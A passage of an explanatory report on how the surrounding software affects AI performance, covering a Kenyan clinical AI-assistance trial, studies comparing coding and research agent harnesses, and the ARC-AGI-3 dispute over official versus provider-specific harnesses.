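| Clinic B | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 44 of 1,500 (2.9%) | 35 of 1,500 (2.3%) |

The tool reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because most of its patients were at the clinic with more failures. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It is only the most likely explanation for Agweyu and colleagues' results, because they do not say why the results reversed or give the number of failures at each clinic. Differences between officers may also have contributed.

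The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it doesn't establish a benefit. Its interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase, so it is consistent with no effect. The estimate amounts to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to one more. The raw difference, eight failures among more than 9,000 patients, is equally weak evidence of harm. Michigan Public reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant, a description that doesn't show that the group with the tool had more failures.

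### Better plans, similar recoveries

The panel reviewed notes from 2,000 visits and rated the notes higher when the officer had AI Consult. The odds ratios were 1.74 for an appropriate diagnosis, 1.71 for an appropriate treatment plan and 1.68 for thorough notes, all highly significant. These results from the independent trial support the main finding of the OpenAI-funded study.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the model's red-alert outputs and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Following part of the advice can be reasonable if the officer acts on the important part and skips a test the clinic can't do. But the panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases, so officers still left much good advice unused.

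How much the care itself changed is less certain. Officers could copy parts of the model's suggestions into the record, which would improve the notes even if they treated the patient no differently. The trial found no significant difference in how officers used malaria drugs or antibiotics for fever, or in how they diagnosed and treated high blood pressure. Some prescriptions probably did change, because spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents that the model cost to run. But the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

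*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) found a similar split at two Nigerian clinics, where health workers revised their care plans after feedback from a model. Academic doctors who later read the notes preferred the revised plans, but doctors who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. Notes leave out much of what a doctor learns from seeing the patient, so a plan that looks better to someone reading only the notes may not be better for the patient.

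Penda's trial might not have detected real improvements in care. Many people who visit a primary care clinic have illnesses that clear up without treatment, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The patient with tonsillitis would probably have felt better within 14 days whether or not anyone noticed the anaemia.

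The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect. If treatment failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the earlier study, the failure rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.7%, but Agweyu and colleagues had planned for only enough patients to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior researcher, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

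The comparison may also have understated the tool's effect. Clinicians across Penda's clinics could use the first version in 2024, so many officers in the control group had presumably already learned from it. Control officers also worked alongside colleagues who had the new version. Officers in the AI group may have acted on fewer alerts because they no longer had the previous month's coaching and rankings. Nobody has tested whether restoring them would help patients.

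AI Consult may also help by catching rare but serious cases. Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old whose fever and stuffy nose she took for a cold. After a yellow alert for a high heart rate prompted her to check the child's heart, she heard a murmur and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Such a case could matter enormously to one family but barely change a clinic's two-week failure rate. Following children with suspected heart defects for a year would measure that benefit better, but it would cover only one of the hundreds of problems AI Consult checks for.

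## Coding and research agents: one model in different harnesses

Penda rebuilt the software around GPT-4o, but a clinician still read each alert and decided what to do. A coding agent acts on the model's output directly, and its user may not look at the work until the end. The harness therefore has to supply information and catch mistakes that the user otherwise would. Researchers can measure the harness's effect on the score S(m, h, u, t) by leaving out the user, keeping the model and tasks fixed, and changing only h. They did this repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, and the effect ranged from almost no difference to a near doubling of the score.

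### One turn of the loop

An agent works in a loop in which the model proposes an action, and the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) shows one turn in which a model repairs a bug in SymPy, a Python library for mathematics.

The harness first assembles the prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available commands, the bug report and a record of earlier turns. The latest entry shows only part of a 3,093-line file because the harness displays at most 100 lines at a time. The model replies with a brief thought (the code should check that all the powers are the same) and a command to replace lines 404 to 407.

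So far the model has only written text, and the file is unchanged. The harness picks out the command, makes the replacement and runs a *linter*, a program that checks code for mistakes such as wrong indentation. If the edit broke the code, the harness discards it, shows the model the error and prompts it to try again. Otherwise it displays the new lines and starts the next turn. The run ends when the model submits its work or the cost reaches $4.

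Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the model's part of the loop as

a_t ~ π(· | c(s_t)),

where s_t is everything that has happened by turn t, c is the harness's selection from it, and a_t is the model's next action. The model never receives s_t, only c(s_t). If the harness leaves out an earlier result, the model has no other way to recall it, which is what went wrong in Claude Code in March 2026.

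The harness resends the prompt at every turn, so small design decisions add up. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured the fixed part of the prompt, which consists of the system prompt and tool descriptions. It was 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in the open-source coding agent OpenCode, and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line.

### Commands for a model instead of a person

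Early coding agents typically used the Linux shell, the command line programmers use. Many shell commands have dozens of options, and a successful edit may produce no output, so the model can't tell that it worked. Yang and colleagues built SWE-agent, which adds a few simple commands for searching, viewing and editing files. With a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite using SWE-agent and 11.0% using the shell alone. Without the example, it solved 16.3% and 7.3%. The paper's introduction reports a larger difference of 10.7 points because it compares SWE-agent with the example to the shell without it.

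Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the harness at a time:

| Version of SWE-agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Standard | 18.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search that shows one result at a time | 12.0% |
| File viewer showing 30 lines | 14.3% |
| File viewer showing the whole file | 12.7% |
| Full output of every earlier turn, not just the last five | 15.0% |

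The model did worse with a search tool that showed one result at a time, as text editors do, than with no search commands at all, because it tended to go through every match until it ran out of money or context. A person would usually give up and search for something more specific. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%.

With 300 tasks, a difference of three points is nine tasks and could easily be chance. Without the edit command, the agent solved 23 fewer tasks, a difference less likely to be chance.

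### Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper using the paper's code and data. It is part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that runs many models in the same standard harnesses. In November 2025, HAL reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% on the hardest version of CORE-Bench in the project's own harness, CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the team that the model did far better in a harness based on Claude Code.

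The team checked the result and published it in December in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, along with scores for three other Claude models:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.5 also cost less to run in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. HAL's pages *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* list $87 for the Claude Code run and $169 for the CORE-Agent run, not counting discounts on repeated text.

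The often-quoted score of 95% includes corrections to the grading. The benchmark accepted numerical answers within a range that its developers calculated from their own three runs. When all three runs agreed exactly, the range had no width, and a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. Some questions also allowed more than one valid reading. The team marked Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks as correct and removed another task because its data had disappeared from the internet. These corrections are unrelated to the harness, and the team describes them only for the Claude Code run, so the fair comparison is between 42% and 78%.

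Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing the variation in such a table into parts:

total variance = model + harness + interaction.

The model part comes from differences between the rows' averages, and the harness part from differences between the columns' averages. The remainder is the interaction, which reflects that a harness may help one model more than another. For the four Claude models, the shares are about 32% for the model, 31% for the harness and 37% for the interaction. The benchmark has only 45 tasks, so chance contributes to all three shares, and Opus 4.1's reversal is a difference of only four tasks. But Opus 4.5 solved 16 more tasks in Claude Code, which is hard to attribute to chance.

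### What the 2026 studies measured

In a 2026 analysis of HAL's data for 18 models, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues concluded that harnesses explain more of the variation in price-performance than models do. The benchmark and the logarithm of the cost accounted for about 52% of the variation in accuracy, and adding the harness to these predictors improved the prediction more than adding the model did. They measured accuracy as ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of tasks solved, so a rise from 94% to 95% counts about five times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%.

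The analysis accounts for cost, so a harness that spends ten times as much as another to reach the same accuracy does badly, even though their accuracy scores would tie. In the most extreme cases, switching from HAL's general-purpose harness to one designed for the benchmark gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues caution that their results are relative to that one general-purpose harness, in which the model must write Python code for every action. The specialist harnesses may also fit their own benchmarks too closely to do well elsewhere.

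*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that tested five models in three harnesses. It used 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves searching the web and reading files. In the first harness, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting in a simple loop. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, using the same model for all three. In the third, the model writes a plan and then carries it out. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

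This 28-point gap excludes attempts that failed because of a software fault in requests to Anthropic's models, which mostly affected the two more structured harnesses. If those attempts count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. The true effect may be somewhere in between, since the fault could have occurred more often on difficult questions. Starace also acknowledges that the simple loop had different tools. It had no text editor and used a web browser instead of a search tool, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loop's structure.

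Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found much smaller differences in scores. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks:

| Harness | Solved (Qwen / MiniMax) | Tokens per solved task (Qwen / MiniMax) |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% / 38% | 28,000 / 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% / 46% | 841,000 / 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% / 46% | 1,148,000 / 1,547,000 |

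The 40-fold difference in tokens between Goose and OpenCode looks too large. The published totals imply that Goose used about 14,000 tokens per attempt, or fewer than 800 per turn. That is less than mini-SWE-agent's fixed text, even though Goose loads a list of the project's files in advance and a harness normally resends its history at every turn. Goose reports only one total, which may not cover every call to the model. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust but mention token accounting as a possible contributor. The totals for OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode, which they calculated in the same way, differed by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8.

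The harnesses also failed in different ways. Goose usually stopped without a solution, OpenHands-SDK sometimes submitted a plausible but wrong one, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. A programmer might prefer the harness that stops, since a wrong solution takes time to detect.

### Why the answers differ

None of these studies shows how much the score would have changed if the researchers had rerun the same harness. Liu and Han tested this with seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks from pass to fail or the reverse. Switching harness also changed 13%, and switching model changed 26%. On 445 easier tasks, they ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons, and no harness was consistently best.

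Small studies can easily miss a real effect or show one that isn't real. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, researchers would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. Vats and Golev used 50 tasks, so their results are compatible with no effect on scores or with quite a large one.

The effect of changing the harness also depends on the benchmark. An agent can do most SWE-bench work with a command line, so any competent harness gives the model much the same abilities. Liu and Han found that agents edited nearly the same set of files after a change of harness as after a rerun. In GAIA, the answer may be on a web page that one browsing tool can reach more easily than another.

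Any alternative looks good when compared with a weak baseline. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% when minimally connected to the benchmark and 73.4% when fully connected. The higher score reflects the quality of the connection as much as the quality of the harness.

Differences between harnesses are also easier to see when the agent has little context and time. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a coding agent to a context window of 20,480 tokens and eight minutes per attempt. With a harness that shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work, the agent solved 72 of 169 tasks, compared with 43 when the harness kept the full conversation. Most of those tasks would have fit in a window many times larger.

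Zhang and colleagues argue that among comparable frontier models, the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks. They point out that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, while six leading models in the standard harness were within 4.9 points of one another. They say their claim would be refuted by an experiment that varies both and finds more variance between models than between harnesses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) comes close to such an experiment. Across three open-weight models, three harnesses and 642 tasks, the choice of task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%.

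When established coding harnesses have enough room to work, the choice of harness usually changes scores by a few points. Costs vary more. In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another. The simplest harness was not always the cheapest, because some models needed more turns in it.

### Comparing a harness with more training

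Another way to judge a harness is to ask how much extra training would give the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the *compute-equivalent gain*. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C scores 40% on a benchmark, and a new harness raises its score to 55%. One then estimates C′, the amount of training computing that a model would need to reach 55% without the harness. The gain is

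CEG = C′ / C.

If C′ is five times C, the harness improves performance on that benchmark as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. The same measure applies to other ways of improving a trained model. Davidson and colleagues estimated that chain-of-thought prompting was equivalent to more than a 9-fold increase on many benchmarks. Their estimate for InstructGPT's tuning was more than 3,900-fold at following instructions, but they found no gain on many other language tasks.

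An agent harness called LATS had a gain of more than 10 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with a basic few-shot prompt. It also made each answer about 80 times as expensive. The extra cost could be worthwhile for someone who has one hard problem and can't train a model, but not for a company that answers millions of routine requests. LATS would score much lower on Gundlach and colleagues' measure, which counts the cost of running the model. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single estimate.

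### Why a harness suits one model and not another

Some mismatches have a simple technical cause. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses in Liu and Han's larger set of tasks. The model's replies sometimes hit a length limit. Claude Code then prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. Raising the limit seemed to help, though the improvement was not statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

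Training can also fit a model to a harness. If a developer uses reinforcement learning inside one harness, the model learns which of that harness's actions tend to succeed. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) divides the result into two terms, which in simplified form are

result = ceiling(h) − mismatch(m, h).

The ceiling is the best that any model could do in the harness, and the mismatch is how much performance a particular model loses by using the harness badly. In one experiment, a new harness let a model send several mouse clicks at once. This raised the ceiling slightly but raised the mismatch by about ten times as much, so the model did worse. After further training in the new harness, the model did better than it would have with the same training in the old one, so developers who compared the harnesses without retraining the model would have rejected the better design.

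*CoTrace* (2026) reports a similar effect on SWE-bench Lite. In mini-SWE-agent, fine-tuning a model on examples lowered its solve rate from 34.7% to 24.7%. The fine-tuned model solved 35.0% of tasks in a harness developed alongside it, and attempts that ended without a proposed code change fell from 155 to 64. Training a model to copy a stronger one does not reliably solve the problem. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), a weaker model's success rate fell from 78.0% to 63.1% after it trained on a stronger model's successful runs in the same harness.

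Training a model with several harnesses may help it work in others. *Harness-S* (2026) trained a small Qwen model this way, using related harnesses, and the method's advantage over other training methods carried over to Claude Code and OpenClaw, another agent harness. The model still scored lower in both than in its original harness.

A company that makes both the model and the harness can adjust each to the other. The HAL team suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, which could explain the CORE-Bench result. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that such tuning could concentrate the industry, because outside developers cannot train Claude in their own harnesses. They say they cannot tell from their data whether Anthropic benefits in this way.

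The HAL team's other hypothesis was that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. Later results fit this better. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, estimated how long a task Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete, and found that neither company's harness outperformed METR's own. Liu and Han found that Claude Code with Opus 5.5 had no lead on the hardest coding tasks and led by about 2 points on the rest. Claude Code may simply be a good harness that let Opus 4.5 work freely, while CORE-Agent was a poor one for that model.

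### Do stronger models need less harness?

It seems natural that a more capable model would depend less on the software around it. Starace predicted this before running the GAIA experiment and measured the gap between each model's best and worst harness. The figures below leave out the attempts affected by the software fault:

| Model | Gap on easier questions | Gap on harder questions |
|---|---|---|
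| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

The gap between harnesses shrank steadily from the smallest Claude model to the largest on the easier questions, but it did not shrink on the harder ones, where Opus gained more from the structured harnesses than most other models did. Starace therefore rejected the prediction that the gap shrinks as models get stronger. GPT-5.5's small gap shows that a strong model can be fairly insensitive to the choice of harness, but strength alone does not guarantee this.

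Starace also turned off the models' built-in reasoning to save money. A harness that makes a model plan before acting may add much less when the model already plans. Liu and Han found some tentative evidence of this when they turned off Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's reasoning. Its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but did not fall in Claude Code or OpenCode. The 28-point gap may therefore overstate what Opus 4.7 would gain in ordinary use.

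Coding results give the prediction more support. GPT-4 Turbo needed special editing commands in 2024. Two years later, Opus 5.5 solved 37 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks with only a command line, compared with 36 or 37 in Claude Code and 38 in OpenCode. Removing Claude Code's file-editing tools changed the older Opus 5's score by at most one task. Contributors to SWE-agent now maintain mini-SWE-agent, which dropped the special commands.

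Strong models no longer seem to need help with operations they have mastered, such as editing a file. They still need access to the right information, and any model can do worse in a harness that leaves out that information or cuts off a reply. On harder tasks, strong models may also benefit more from a good harness than weak models, which may fail whatever tools they have.

### Harnesses that models rewrite

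Developers usually try to improve a harness by reading records of failed runs and changing the prompts or tools, but these changes don't always help much. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 successive releases of one harness, all tested with the same model. Scores showed no significant gain over those releases, while token use nearly doubled.

In *automatic harness evolution*, a model studies failed attempts, rewrites the harness, tests the new version and repeats the process. Zhang and colleagues cite a method called Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), which raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0%.

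Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, first published in July, objected that such gains might come from trying each task many times. They gave simpler methods the same budget of five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and averaged the results for three models:

| Method | Solved, without access to the tests | Solved by at least one attempt, with access to the tests |
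|---|---|---|
| One attempt in the original harness | 68.2% | n/a |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five successive revisions of the solution | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness rewritten for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A separate harness rewritten for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

When the agent had no tests, the model chose among the five independent attempts. Trying again did at least as well on average as rewriting the harness. With tests available, the best rewritten harness solved 69.7% in one attempt, compared with 67.6% for the original.

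Earlier studies had also improved the harness on the same tasks they used for the final score. When Wang and colleagues split the benchmark and tested the rewritten harness on 34 new tasks, it averaged 63.2%, the same as the original harness. With so few tasks, they could have missed a gain of a few points. They also switched off the part of AHE that looks up harnesses other people have published, so they did not test the full method.

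*HarnessCompass* (2026), by contrast, offers some evidence that harness improvements developed with one model can help another. Its method used GPT-5.4 to improve a harness that began with only a command line. With the improved harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on tasks that had played no part in the process rose from 70.2% to 73.6%. That 3.4-point gain could be chance, however, because Liu and Han cite research in which reruns of an unchanged set-up differed by up to 6 points.

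Wang and colleagues did find clear gains in long games, where an agent gets frequent feedback and needs more than a command line. The model rewrote the harness separately for each game. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no instructions, Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 when it revised its play in a fixed harness and 77.5 when it rewrote the harness. GPT-5.6 Terra's average rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote tools to do things such as compare successive frames of a game. On five other games, the average improvement was 11%.

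The starting harness for ARC-AGI-3 already included a good deal of human work, and how much it helped depended on the model. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 4.6 in OpenAI's ordinary Codex harness and 21.1 in the specialised starting harness. Opus 4.8 did no better in the specialised harness than in plain Claude Code.

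## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two official scores

ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games in which models gained a lot by rewriting their own harness, also led to a dispute about which harness should produce a model's official score. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, launched it in March 2026 with one minimal harness for every model. Since September, it has published results from two harnesses. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

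### Games without instructions

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, and the designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine the rules the player has learned. In one game, code-named tu93, the player has to get through a maze and disarm turrets. In another, g50t, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to plan each run so that ghosts hold switches open at the right moments.

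The ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing models through their makers' APIs, and 55 fully private games for a competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The 100% human score in the foundation's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) means that people can solve every game, not that a typical person would get full marks.

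The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level a model completes,

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%,

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is roughly the median number among the people who finished that level. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the human baseline gets 1%. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count as actions. ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human number on a level, by which point finishing would earn it only 4%.

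The game's score is an average weighted toward later levels, with a weight of 1 for level 1, 2 for level 2, and so on. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a six-level game, where the weights add up to 21, a model that finishes only the first three levels and takes twice as many actions as a human gets 25% on each, and (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 21, or about 7%, for the game. If it took as many actions as a human, it would get 29%. A low score can therefore come from using too many actions or from getting stuck partway through.

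### Under 1% at launch

In March, no frontier model reached 1% on the semi-private games. The first column below gives the launch scores from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and the second gives the scores from the April version of the technical paper.

| Model | March | April version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
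| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

In between, ARC Prize had made the human baseline easier to match. It had originally used the second-best of the ten people who tried each game. The models' ranking also changed, but it means very little when scores are this close to zero.

The official harness gave the models no tools and only a few sentences of instructions. These told the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. ARC Prize wanted to measure how well a model copes with something new, and a harness with built-in game-playing strategies would partly measure the skill of the people who designed it. To show this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, argued that a general intelligence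 should be able to solve the games without instructions or tools, since ordinary people can. A shared harness also made it easier to compare models from different companies.

ARC Prize supported this policy with a test of Opus 4.6. In a version of the game TR87, the model scored 0% in the official set-up and 97.1% with a harness from researchers at Duke University. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% in both set-ups. ARC Prize concluded that hand-built harnesses do well on games their designers have seen but not on others. The Decoder described TR87 as known and BP35 as unfamiliar.

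The results are weak evidence that harnesses work only on games their designers have seen. By the foundation's own account, the researchers built their harnesses around three games (ls20, ft09 and vc33) and had no access to the rest of the public set. If so, TR87 was also new to the Duke team, and their harness worked almost perfectly on one unfamiliar game and not at all on another. That is a good reason not to judge a harness by a few games. The TR87 result also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and play well, although its official score did not reflect this.

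### Two explanations for the same failures

ARC Prize looked for the cause in the models. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning records from the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Both often noticed what a key did without working out how it helped them win. They also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout. According to ARC Prize, Opus 4.7 solved the first level of ka59 without learning the game. It finished that level in 37 actions with a wrong idea of what clicking did, relied on the same idea in the second level, and never recovered.

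OpenAI examined some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts in July and blamed much of the confusion on the harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the thinking behind them. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, a practice OpenAI calls *rolling truncation*.

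A grid written as text takes up 4,096 characters, so the history had room for at most 42 grids. By comparison, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *PRO-LONG* that GPT-5.5 typically took 157 and 213 actions to finish even the two shortest games it consistently completed in their harness.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's earlier thinking in the conversation. *Compaction* replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The limit on history length was about the same as before, so the gain did not come from a larger context window.

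### How forgetting costs points

The game cd82 shows why these settings matter. One key rotates a container, another dips it in paint, and the player has to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. Opus 4.7 discovered both keys within six actions but never combined them into a plan, and it scored 0%. Anthropic's API may have treated its reasoning differently from OpenAI's, so this is only an illustration of how a forgetful harness could affect a model:

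1. The model presses the first key and sees the container turn. In its private reasoning, it works out that the direction of the container determines which side gets painted, and it plans to turn it twice more before dipping. Its reply contains only the key press.
2. The harness deletes the reasoning. On the next turn the model can see that the container moved, but it has lost both the explanation and the plan.
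3. The model has to interpret the game again. It may reach the same conclusion, which wastes tokens, or a different one, which it then spends actions testing.
4. After about 40 more actions, the first experiment drops out of the history. Now the model has lost the evidence as well as the conclusion.
5. A later level requires the same rule together with a new one. The model has to rediscover the old rule on a level that counts for more of the score.

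Suppose working out the rules takes 3,000 tokens and choosing a move takes another 400. Over 100 moves, a model that works out the rules again before each move writes 340,000 tokens, while one that remembers them writes 43,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model with a better memory can write so much less and still play better.

The scoring formula magnifies the effect of extra actions. If the human baseline for a level is 20 actions, a model that needs 25 gets 64%, and one that needs 40 because it repeats its experiments gets 25%. By the same formula, GPT-5.6 Sol could have nearly tripled its score by completing the same levels with about 40% fewer actions. But with the new settings it also completed more levels, at least in the game OpenAI chose for its video. It completed all six levels of that game, while no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

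### Comparing across different games

GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI's experiment used the public games, so the difference between 7.8% and its 38.3% can't be attributed to the two settings alone. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* has a similar problem, because it compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's official record of 30.2%, which was set on different games and with a different harness. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) dates that record to July 24, five days before OpenAI published its objection.

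One kind of score can't easily be converted into the other. The technical paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games in the official harness, contrary to the policy's prediction that models will do worse on them.

OpenAI ran the experiment itself and had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the 25-point difference is too large to dismiss as chance. Fox and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 five times on the same games in one harness and estimated the uncertainty in its average score at about 3.5 points. A single run's score would be less certain, but probably not by enough to account for the difference.

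### Chollet's response

ARC Prize first defended the shared harness as the fairest way to compare models. Chollet then drew a distinction that allowed OpenAI's settings. He accepted general API settings if the provider had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer could use them, but still rejected harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but considered it tolerable if ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost clearly. The Decoder took this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

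Chollet's comparison with ordinary people arguably favours OpenAI. The human testers had no tools, but they could remember what they were thinking one move earlier, so deleting a model's thoughts after each action makes the game harder for the model than it was for them. The technical paper also predicted that good general ideas from harnesses would move behind companies' APIs, as step-by-step reasoning had done. Retained reasoning is a clear example.

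The original harness also has some merit. It carried each reply forward, so a model could have recorded its conclusions in its replies, and a model that can decide for itself what to remember is arguably more general than one that relies on its maker's software. In June, ARC Prize had already changed the prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, as it announced in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra later took such notes very well. In one game it wrote "rotate=(49,18)" to record which cell to click to rotate an object, and it listed planned moves in similar shorthand.

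### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

In early September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in both set-ups and announced that it would report both from then on. The *Standard harness* is the same for every company and keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses the company's own features for managing long conversations, which for OpenAI means retained reasoning and compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort:

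| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

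The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are each harness's best score, and they come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. The adapter's drop from 99.9% at high effort to 98.6% at maximum is probably chance, since ARC Prize's policy is to run each effort level only once.

The adapter helped most at low reasoning effort, where it added more than 80 points. A model without its earlier reasoning can partly make up for the loss by reasoning at length again before each move, but at low effort it has little room to do so. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered, although scores so close to 100% would hide most differences.

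In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This may be because, with private reasoning switched off, it did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness kept. At low effort, it may have thought privately and then lost the result. The run with no reasoning was also the most expensive, which would fit with longer replies.

That row also suggests that something besides retained reasoning helped, since the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% with no private reasoning to retain. Much of that gain may come from compaction, which keeps a summary of early experiments that truncation would delete. ARC Prize would have to test the two settings separately to find out.

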